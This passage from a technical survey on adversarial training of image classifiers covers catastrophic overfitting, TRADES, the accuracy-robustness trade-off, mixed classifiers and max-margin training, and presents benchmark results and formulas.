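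A third fix, from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), perturbs the weights as well as the images. Before each update, the trainer shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss on the attacked images, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights for which the loss stays low when they change slightly, but it adds about one forward and backward pass per step.

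In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), small weight perturbations raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, and larger ones lowered it considerably. Most of the benefit came from suppressing robust overfitting. Early stopping addresses much the same problem, so using both should improve robust accuracy by less than the sum of their separate gains.

Researchers have not settled why robust overfitting happens. One explanation, proposed in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), is that the network relies less and less on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks.

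### The cost of ten steps

An ordinary training step takes one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. An adversarial training step with a ten-step attack takes 11 of each, ten for the attack and one to update the weights.

An adversarial training step can take less than 11 times the compute of an ordinary step. Debenedetti and colleagues count a backward pass as twice the work of a forward pass. Roughly half of the backward pass computes gradients for the weights, which the attack can skip. If a forward pass is one unit, an ordinary step takes three units and each of the 10 attack steps takes two, so the whole adversarial step takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units, or 7.7 times as much as an ordinary step. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* gives a factor of nine, probably because its loss also uses the unaltered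 image.

Mądry and colleagues' network took more than 80 hours to train. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reduced seven-step training to 69 minutes with a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, though they used a different network, which reached 50.69% accuracy under PGD attack. To reduce training time further, they had to use fewer attack steps.

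### When one-step training collapses

The attack that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method, which moves every value by the full 8/255 in a single step. Training on it takes two forward and two backward passes per weight update. A network that Wong and colleagues trained this way had 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD.

The robustness disappears suddenly, a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. In one run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who measured only accuracy under the training attack would have thought the model had become much more robust.

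A single step finds the worst change only if the gradient is the same throughout the allowed region. The network can therefore lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by curving the loss surface so that the step lands on a harmless change. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found that a collapsed network resisted one-step changes of 6/255 but often misclassified images changed by only 2/255 in the same direction. Once a network is in this state, the attack produces almost no harmful images, so training has almost no examples that would correct the problem.

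Wong and colleagues fixed the problem by starting from a random point in the allowed region, taking a step of 10/255 and clipping the result. The network reached 46.06% accuracy under PGD after 12 minutes of training. With a step of 16/255, its accuracy under PGD collapsed again. They thought the random start helped by making the attacks more varied.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by forcing ten-step PGD training to change every input value by exactly 8/255, up or down. This removed most of the variety, but robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for standard PGD training. They found that the random start reduces the average change to about 7/255 per value. A one-step attack of 7/255 without a random start worked almost as well as one with it, giving 45.35% robust accuracy compared with 45.60%. Smaller steps stay where the gradient is more nearly constant.

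This also explains why the random start is a fragile fix. At a perturbation budget of 10/255, robust accuracy still collapsed to 0% with it. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that in longer runs at the usual budget, the random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a more direct repair, GradAlign, which penalizes the network when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point have different directions. It prevented the collapse in their tests at larger budgets too, but it is slow. Pan and Yao's measurements on CIFAR-10 compare it with other methods, all with the same ResNet-18 and 100 epochs:

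| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 min |
| One step | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 min |
| One step, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 min |
| One step, GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 min |
| One step, LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 min |
| One step, NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 min |

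Plain one-step training scores above zero here because early stopping picks weights from before the collapse. NuAT penalizes differences between the network's outputs on original and attacked images, and LIET removes information about the correct label from the attack. Both take less than half the time of PGD with averaging and score within about half a point of it.

A method that does well on CIFAR-10 may still do poorly on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, NuAT's robust accuracy was only 14.41%, while LIET's was 26.64%.

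A repair described in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) has the same problem. Shortly before a collapse, the attack begins to lower the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. In that work, penalizing these abnormal examples prevented the collapse. But when Teymourian and colleagues tried the penalty on PathMNIST, a set of medical images of tissue, robust accuracy was 1.89%. Their own method, SORA, reached 35.54% with the same settings they used on every other dataset.

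SORA adjusts the step size to how curved the loss surface is. It compares the slope of the loss along the attack direction at the end of the step with the slope at the start. If the ratio of the two is v, the largest allowed step for the next batch is

$$\alpha^{*}=\min\left(\frac{16}{255},\;\frac{0.02}{1-v}\right)$$

For a perfectly straight surface, v is 1 and the step takes its maximum value. If the slope halves along the way, the step is 0.04, or about 10 levels. SORA then draws a separate step between zero and α* for each value in the image. Training already computes nearly everything needed for v, so the method adds almost no computation. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step nearly all the time, but on PathMNIST it kept readjusting it.

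The angle between the two gradients also gives an early warning. In one run, it began to widen about 50 batches before one-step and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) studied the collapse by saving both the current and the averaged weights every 100 batches during one-step training. Between two saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% with the current weights but stayed between 44% and 46% with the averaged weights.

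Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robust accuracy lost between 69% and 77% of its value. Because the loss changes so little, minimizing it does almost nothing to move the weights back.

The remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best. This fails with plain one-step training because the average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore combined the reset with penalties on differences between outputs for original and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. With the reset, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, practically the same as PGD with averaging, and took about half the time to reach.

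Pan calculates that, with only four runs, the true collapse rate could be as high as 53%. The outcome is also sensitive to the timing of the reset. In one run, a threshold of ten points instead of eight delayed the reset by an epoch. The average had deteriorated by then, and the run ended at 7.94%. Another run lost its robustness on test images while its robustness on the held-out images still looked fine, and this kind of monitoring cannot catch that failure.

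### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects against the changes that the inner maximum covers, and the protection weakens quickly outside that set. A network that is robust to every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 is guaranteed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03, but the usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about 16 times larger. Within that limit, an attacker can change a single color value by 127 levels, a change that ℓ∞ training at 8/255 never includes. Conversely, robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes of only about 2.3 levels.

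These are worst-case guarantees, and networks often do better in practice. Mądry and colleagues' digit network, trained on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, kept good accuracy under PGD attacks with quite large ℓ2 changes. But its accuracy dropped sharply once the ℓ∞ limit was slightly above 0.3.

Training with a larger budget improves robustness only up to a limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 30.65% robust accuracy with ten-step training and testing at 16/255, compared with about 50% for training and testing at 8/255. No method can succeed at budgets above 0.5, because an attacker could then turn every image the same grey.

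*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) includes several norms in the min-max objective by taking the inner maximum over all of them. The trainer still has to decide in advance which changes to include. Shifting a picture sideways by a pixel or two, which people barely notice, can change values along every sharp edge by far more than eight levels.

Classifiers look much less robust in tests with many kinds of attack than on the usual leaderboards. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested leading CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, spatial and semantic changes, and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness. That gap depends heavily on the choice and strength of attacks, so the figure is a rough guide.

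Talluri also cites an earlier and larger comparison, MultiRobustBench (2023), which tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Newer networks had better average accuracy, but the networks did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack.

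## TRADES: the price of robustness in ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on ordinary images than normally trained ones. PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about eight percentage points. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. TRADES is a version of adversarial training with a setting that controls how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

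### Two ways to fail

A classifier can fail on an input under attack in two ways. Either it gets the unaltered input wrong, or it gets the input right but the decision boundary is so close that an attacker can push the input across. No input belongs to both groups, so the shares add up exactly:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Here R_rob is the robust error, R_nat is the ordinary error on unaltered inputs, and R_bdy is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but with a margin of ε or less. The boundary error is therefore ordinary accuracy minus robust accuracy.

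The ordinarily trained network on RobustBench has an ordinary error of 5.2% and a boundary error of 94.8%. Mądry and colleagues' network has an ordinary error of 12.7% and, under 20-step PGD, a boundary error of 41.5%. Adversarial training cut the boundary error by more than half but more than doubled the ordinary error.

Plain PGD training uses only attacked images, so its loss lumps the two errors together. TRADES gives each its own term:

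$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The first term of the TRADES loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The second term penalizes the difference between the network's output probabilities on that image and on an altered copy. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The training algorithm searches for the allowed change that makes this divergence largest. The search has to start from a slightly altered copy of the image, because the divergence has zero gradient at the image itself.

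The second term doesn't involve the correct label, so the trainer can also apply it to unlabelled images. The term would be zero for a network that gave every image the same answer, and only the first term penalizes such a network.

The weight β determines which network has the lower loss. Suppose that, with two classes, one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image but 0.4 after the worst allowed change, so the attack succeeds. A second, less confident network gives it 0.7 and 0.6, so the attack fails. The first network has the lower loss when β = 0.1 (0.16 compared with 0.36), but the second has the lower loss when β = 6 (0.49 compared with 3.41).

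For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that a loss of this type bounds how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible ordinary error, and that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all data and all classifiers. They extended the method to more than two classes as a heuristic, without extending the proof.

### What the weight does in practice

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20-step PGD at a budget of about 8/255:

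| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As β rises, each point of accuracy gained under attack comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and adds 18.2 points under attack, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and adds only 6.0 under attack. On handwritten digits, an easier task, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

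With β = 6 and a larger network of the type Mądry and colleagues used, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD. Mądry and colleagues' network had 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% under the same attack. Rice and colleagues' later results suggest that part of TRADES's lead over plain PGD training came from early stopping. An entry based on TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

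Small values of β can also make a network look more robust than it is. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained two CIFAR-100 networks with β = 3 that differed only in random seed. One had 24.4% accuracy under PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The other had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Most of that drop came from Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so the second network had gradient masking.

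With batches of 128 images and a high learning rate, Li and colleagues saw this in all ten runs at β = 1, all ten at β = 3 and one of ten at β = 6. They suggest that the loss is the cause, because the attack maximizes the difference between two of the network's outputs while training minimizes the same difference, so the network can learn to make the attack's search fail. The problem is less likely with fewer classes, but Zhang and colleagues' figures for small β may still be too high because they come from PGD alone.

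### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Better training may not be able to prevent the loss of clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it trains on.

The label is +1 or −1. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η = 3/√d.

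With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, and the sign of any one of them matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift all the weak features towards the wrong class, moving their mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The sign of their average is then right only 0.13% of the time, even though the change is tiny compared with the noise in each feature. The attack barely affects the first feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

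No way of combining the features avoids this. Suppose a classifier has 99% clean accuracy. The first feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, but the classifier is wrong on only 1% of all inputs, so it must agree with the weak features on at least four fifths of that 5%. After the attack, the other 95% of inputs look exactly like these, with the first feature pointing to one class and the weak features to the other. The classifier therefore agrees with the weak features on at least four fifths of them too, and is wrong each time. Its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

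In general, if the first feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error is δ, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

At 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 76%. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that when the weak features are slightly stronger, ordinary training gives a linear classifier over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training finds the classifier that relies on the first feature.

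They saw signs of the same conflict in real data. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. As the number of images grew, the robust networks became less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones.

### Whether real classes are far enough apart

In that example, the attacker can make an input look like a typical member of the other class, so even the best possible classifier should change its answer. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes don't overlap like this. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair was 0.212 apart, or 54 brightness levels, while the usual limit on attacks allows each pixel value to change by only eight levels. Three other datasets gave similar results,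 apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images.

If images from different classes are always at least 54 levels apart, the simple rule of choosing the class that contains the nearest image is both accurate and robust. If an attacker changes a cat image by eight levels, the result is still within eight levels of a cat image and at least 46 levels from any image from another class.

This rule needs the distance to every possible cat image, but a real classifier has only the ones in its training set. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that nearest-neighbour classifiers that use the training images reach only about 35% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

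The measured distances are also weaker evidence than they seem, because noise in many dimensions produces large distances too. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from Tsipras and colleagues' example, with 10,000 weak features, any two inputs from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. That is over 60 times the attacker's limit of 0.06, yet no classifier for this data is both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements on finite datasets don't guarantee that a perfect classifier exists for the underlying distribution.

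Human vision is probably better evidence that a robust classifier exists, since people easily recognize a cat in a picture when every pixel is off by eight levels. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. So a classifier as robust as a person might be less accurate than the best standard network.

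Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training on a limited number of images may not find it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93.5% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. On unaltered images, the figures were 99.8% and 83.5%. The network had enough capacity to be accurate and robust on its training images, but it did worse on new ones, especially when they were attacked.

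Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed these differences. It raised the accuracy of a TRADES network with β = 6 from 48.6% to 52.3% under PGD attack, without lowering clean accuracy. For plain PGD training, it improved only clean accuracy.

Some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training gives up may buy no robustness at all. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, picked out the training images that a network classified correctly but that a change of only 0.8/255 could flip. When they attacked these images with 0.8/255 instead of the full 8/255, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy hardly changed. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust. (Max-margin adversarial training also gives each image its own budget.)

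*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves a related result for a simple model. Adversarial training on more examples whose class-separating signal is weaker than the attacker's budget raises clean accuracy on similar test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

### What 186 robust networks give up

Papers on new defences usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what a standard network would have scored. For VanillaBench, published in July 2026, Bunzel compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with standard ones. The gaps below are in percentage points of clean accuracy:

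| Benchmark | Robust networks | Mean gap to matched standard network | Exact matches only | Ten most robust: mean gap to best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 networks) | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 networks) | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 networks) | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 networks) | 13.1 |

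A matched standard network has the same architecture as the robust one but is trained in the ordinary way. For 94 of the 184 networks that Bunzel matched, nobody had published a standard accuracy for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used a related one as a proxy. For example, Bunzel used the smaller WideResNet-40-8 as the proxy for WideResNet-70-16, a common choice for robust networks.

The proxies make little difference on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet, where every match is exact. On CIFAR-100, they raise the mean gap by 3.5 points, and at least part of that looks like a mistake. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has 75.13% clean accuracy, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its proxy, so the proxy's accuracy would be 95.34%. That is exactly the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a similar standard network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The mean gap without proxies,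 14.0 points, is therefore more believable, though it comes from only ten networks.

The compared networks have the same architecture but not always the same training data. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks used extra data, so with equal data, robustness could reduce ordinary accuracy by more than 7.6 points.

The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98. Greater robustness doesn't go with lower clean accuracy there, probably because larger networks and more data improve both. The trade-off appears when network size and data are held fixed, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests with different weights on the robustness term.

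### Mixing a robust and a standard network

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. One possible remedy is to train on more unaltered images. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws perturbation budgets at random during training from a range that includes zero, which leaves the image unaltered. Doubling the weight on zero raised a wide network's clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered its accuracy at a budget of 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. A smaller ResNet-18 improved slightly on both.

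Another approach is to run two networks and average their probabilities:

$$p(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(x)$$

At worst, an attacker makes the standard network put all its probability on one wrong class, which adds 1 − α to that class's probability in the mixture. The mixture is still right if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.8, a lead of 0.25 is enough. If α is below one half, the required lead is more than 1, which is impossible, so the mixture is always wrong under this worst-case attack.

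Mixing works because robust networks are usually much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even if the right answers are on attacked images and the wrong ones are on unaltered images. So when the robust network misclassifies an unaltered image, its confidence in the wrong answer is often low enough for the standard network to correct it.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) increases this difference in confidence. It standardizes the robust network's logits, pushes the low ones towards zero and raises the results to a power between 2.7 and 4, which increases large leads and reduces small ones. It also replaces the standard network's probabilities with 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the rest. Neither network needs retraining, and a search over 512 combinations of settings takes seconds once an attack has run on a small set of images. On CIFAR-100, the search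 set α to 0.986, so the standard network can change the robust network's prediction only where the robust network's transformed lead is below about 0.014.

| Dataset | Clean: standard | Clean: robust | Clean: mixed | AutoAttack: robust | AutoAttack: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% | 93.27% | 95.19% | 71.07% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% | 75.22% | 83.08% | 42.67% | 41.80% |
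| ImageNet | 86.18% | 78.92% | 81.48% | 59.56% | 58.50% |

The mixture recovers about half of the lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a little over a third on the other two datasets, but loses roughly one point of robust accuracy. It also has to run both networks, which takes 25% more computation than the robust network alone on CIFAR-10 and twice as much on ImageNet.

The all-or-nothing output of the standard network has no useful gradient, so an unmodified AutoAttack could overestimate the mixture's robustness. Bai and colleagues therefore computed gradients on a smooth substitute. When the substitute kept the full logit transformation, measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.97%, and Square Attack broke 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed. When the gradients could partly bypass the transformation, measured robust accuracy fell to 41.80%, and Square Attack broke no additional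 images.

An earlier version, the adaptive smoothing of Bai, Anderson and colleagues, trains a third network to estimate whether an input is under attack and adjusts α accordingly. On CIFAR-100, it reached higher clean accuracy than MixedNUTS, 85.21%, but only 38.72% under AutoAttack. The smallest gap to the best standard network among VanillaBench's CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255, 4.27 points, also belongs to a mixed classifier. (Bunzel credits MixedNUTS, but the figure matches the 95.23% clean accuracy of adaptive smoothing.)

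On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, mixing an ordinary network with a TRADES network trained at β = 6 also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than training a network with β = 0.1 or 0.3. The user can adjust a mixture after training, whereas changing β requires training a new network.

The improvement comes entirely from lower ordinary error, though. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS reduces ordinary error from 24.8% to 16.9%, while boundary error rises from 32.6% to 41.3%. An attacker can still flip the classifications of nearly all the images that the mixture newly gets right.

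## Max-margin adversarial training: a separate budget for each input

PGD training and TRADES attack every training image with the same perturbation budget. But images differ widely in how close they are to another class, so the same budget can be too large for some and too small for others. Max-margin methods instead aim to maximize each training image's margin, which is its distance from the decision boundary. This requires estimating the margin and changing the weights to increase it.

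### Estimating the margin from the gradient

The margin of a linear classifier is its score divided by the dual norm of its weights. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, applied this formula to deep networks by treating the network as linear around each image:

$$d \approx \frac{z_y-z_i}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_i\|_*}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_i is the logit of another class. The denominator measures how steeply their difference changes with the image. The loss penalizes each image by max(0, γ − d), which is zero once the estimated margin d reaches a target γ. For a misclassified image, d is negative, so the penalty is larger than γ.

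The estimate can be badly wrong because it uses only the slope at the image. Suppose the logit gap at distance δ from an image is 2 − 0.1δ − 1.9δ². At the image, the gap is 2 and falls at a rate of 0.1, so the estimated margin is 2/0.1 = 20. But the gap reaches zero at δ = 1, so the true margin is 1. A network can therefore lower this loss by flattening the logit gap around the training images without moving its boundary.

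Elsayed and colleagues also treated the denominator as a constant when they computed weight updates, because differentiating it takes a lot of computation. An update that doubles every logit therefore appears to double the margin, although the denominator doubles too and the true margin stays the same. This probably encourages large logits, a known cause of gradient masking.

Elsayed and colleagues tested their networks only with one-step and iterative gradient attacks. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 0.1 per value, their loss raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 33% to 44%. In *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025), which used the stronger AutoAttack tests, a CIFAR-10 network trained with a version of this loss had 14.29% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under all four attacks.

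### Training at the nearest boundary point

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, proposed max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which searches for the boundary instead of extrapolating to it. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{\text{correct}}\max\{0,\,d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}+\beta\sum_{\text{wrong}}J_\theta(x_j,y_j)$$

where d_θ is the margin and J an ordinary classification loss. Training enlarges the margin of each correctly classified image until it reaches d_max, and tries to correct the images that the network gets wrong.

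The difficulty is that the margin is itself the result of a search, and its value depends on the weights. Let L be the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so that L is negative where the network is right and zero on the boundary. Let δ* be the shortest change that reaches the boundary, which Ding and colleagues call the shortest successful perturbation. At every point closer to the image than δ*, L is negative. If a small weight update makes L negative at x + δ* as well, the boundary has moved past that point, so the margin has grown. (This assumes that no other boundary point was equally close.)

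For a smooth network and the ℓ2 norm, the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta d=-\frac{\nabla_\theta L(x+\delta^*)}{\|\nabla_x L(x+\delta^*)\|_2}$$

If the loss rises by 2 per unit of distance at the boundary, an update that lowers the loss there by 0.1 moves the boundary about 0.05 farther from the input. Ding and colleagues also proved a weaker version of this result for ReLU networks, whose loss is not smooth.

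In practice, the gradient of L is unstable because the highest wrong logit can switch from one class to another. Ding and colleagues replaced that logit with a smooth maximum of all the wrong logits. The smooth loss is zero where the correct class has probability exactly one half. An attacker moving away from the image reaches such a point no later than the true boundary, so the distance to it is a lower bound on the margin. The gradient of the smooth loss also points in the same direction as that of the cross-entropy. The trainer can therefore use ordinary adversarial training with cross-entropy and set each image's budget to its current margin.

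For each correctly classified image in a batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Run PGD, using the margin stored for this image in the previous epoch as the budget.
2. Keep the direction of the resulting change and use bisection to find where the smooth loss crosses zero along it. If the attack failed, search farther out, and if it succeeded, search closer in.
3. Store the new distance. If it is below d_max, add the image altered by that amount to the training batch.

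PGD may not find the best direction, so this search can overestimate the distance.

Training on this objective alone made the loss nearly flat between an image and its altered copy, which made it harder for PGD to find harmful changes. Ding and colleagues therefore combined the MMA loss, weighted two thirds, with the cross-entropy on all unaltered images, weighted one third. This lowered the loss at the unaltered images and made it rise more steeply towards the boundary.

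### What a fixed budget does to the margin

Adversarial training with a fixed budget doesn't always increase the margin. Suppose the loss at distance δ from an image is 2δ − 1 and the boundary is where the loss is zero, so the margin is 0.5. With a budget of 0.8, the highest loss within reach is 0.6. An update that changes the loss to δ − 0.4 lowers that maximum to 0.4, so it counts as an improvement, but it shrinks the margin from 0.5 to 0.4.

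Training with a budget of 0.3, which is below the margin, would not favour this update because it would raise the loss at 0.3 from −0.4 to −0.1. MMA would not favour it either, because it would raise the loss at the old boundary from 0 to 0.1.

Ding and colleagues proved that fixed-budget training raises a lower bound on the margin when the budget is smaller than the margin, but only an upper bound when the budget is larger. Let ρ be the highest loss within the budget before an update. A successful update lowers the loss below ρ everywhere within the budget, so an attacker has to go farther to reach a loss of ρ. If the budget is smaller than the margin, ρ is negative and the attacker reaches it before the boundary, so this distance is a lower bound on the margin. If the budget is larger, ρ is positive and the attacker reaches it after crossing the boundary, so the distance is an upper bound.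 In the example, the upper bound rises from 0.8 to 1.0 while the margin shrinks.

This suggests starting with a small budget and increasing it, though training with a large budget can still work. PGD training at 8/255 works even though nearly all margins are tiny when training begins. But when Ding and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at a fixed 24/255, it did little better than guessing, with 10.9% clean accuracy. When they raised the budget from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs, clean accuracy was 58.36% and accuracy at 8/255 was 41.13%.

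### How MMA compares with PGD training and TRADES

Ding and colleagues used a 1,000-step attack to estimate the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images after every epoch. At the end of PGD training with a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins under 0.05, compared with 20.4% for MMA with a d_max of 3.0. PGD training had pushed some other margins well beyond 2.5. Both the budget and d_max were far above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which favours MMA because the problems with fixed budgets are worst when the budget is large.

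For ℓ∞ changes, they counted an image as robust only if it survived 320 PGD attacks, including attacks computed on other networks. In the table, the number after each method is its budget or d_max in levels of 255:

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| PGD-16 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
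| MMA-12 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 1.43% |
| MMA-32 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

MMA is much less sensitive to d_max than PGD training is to its budget. Raising the PGD budget from 8 to 16 levels lowers clean accuracy by 16 points, while raising d_max from 12 to 32 lowers it by only four. MMA-32 is also more accurate than PGD-8 under large input changes, but at 8/255 its accuracy is less than a point higher than PGD-8's and almost six points lower than that of TRADES. The TRADES network is larger, which may explain part of that difference.

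MMA later scored considerably lower under AutoAttack. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) lists the MMA-32 network at 41.44% and the TRADES network at 53.08%. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which is also larger than the MMA network, scores 44%. MMA's small lead over plain PGD training at 8/255 may therefore have come from attacks that were too weak. Ding and colleagues had checked for gradient masking with a gradient-free attack on 100 test images, and the attack found no errors that PGD had missed.

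### Smallest margin and average margin

The hinge term in MMA's objective sums how far each image's margin falls short of d_max, so minimizing it maximizes the average margin, with each margin capped at d_max. Support vector machines, the classic large-margin classifiers, instead maximize the smallest margin in the training set, which can conflict with maximizing the average.

Suppose that 99 training points of one class lie at (5, 1) and one lies at (0, 1), and that the other class is their mirror image through the origin. If a linear classifier is trained by gradient descent from zero weights, its weights first move in the direction of the average of these 100 points. The boundary is then about 5.1 from the 99 points and 0.2 from the single one, so the average margin is about 5.05. With further training, the boundary turns until it is horizontal, which raises the smallest margin from 0.2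 to 1 but lowers the average from 5.05 to 1.

Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, observed the same thing in real data. Gradient descent on linearly separable data is known to approach the classifier that maximizes the smallest margin. When they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the smallest margin rose and the average margin fell, even after the classifier had stopped making training errors. The estimated margins of deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern.

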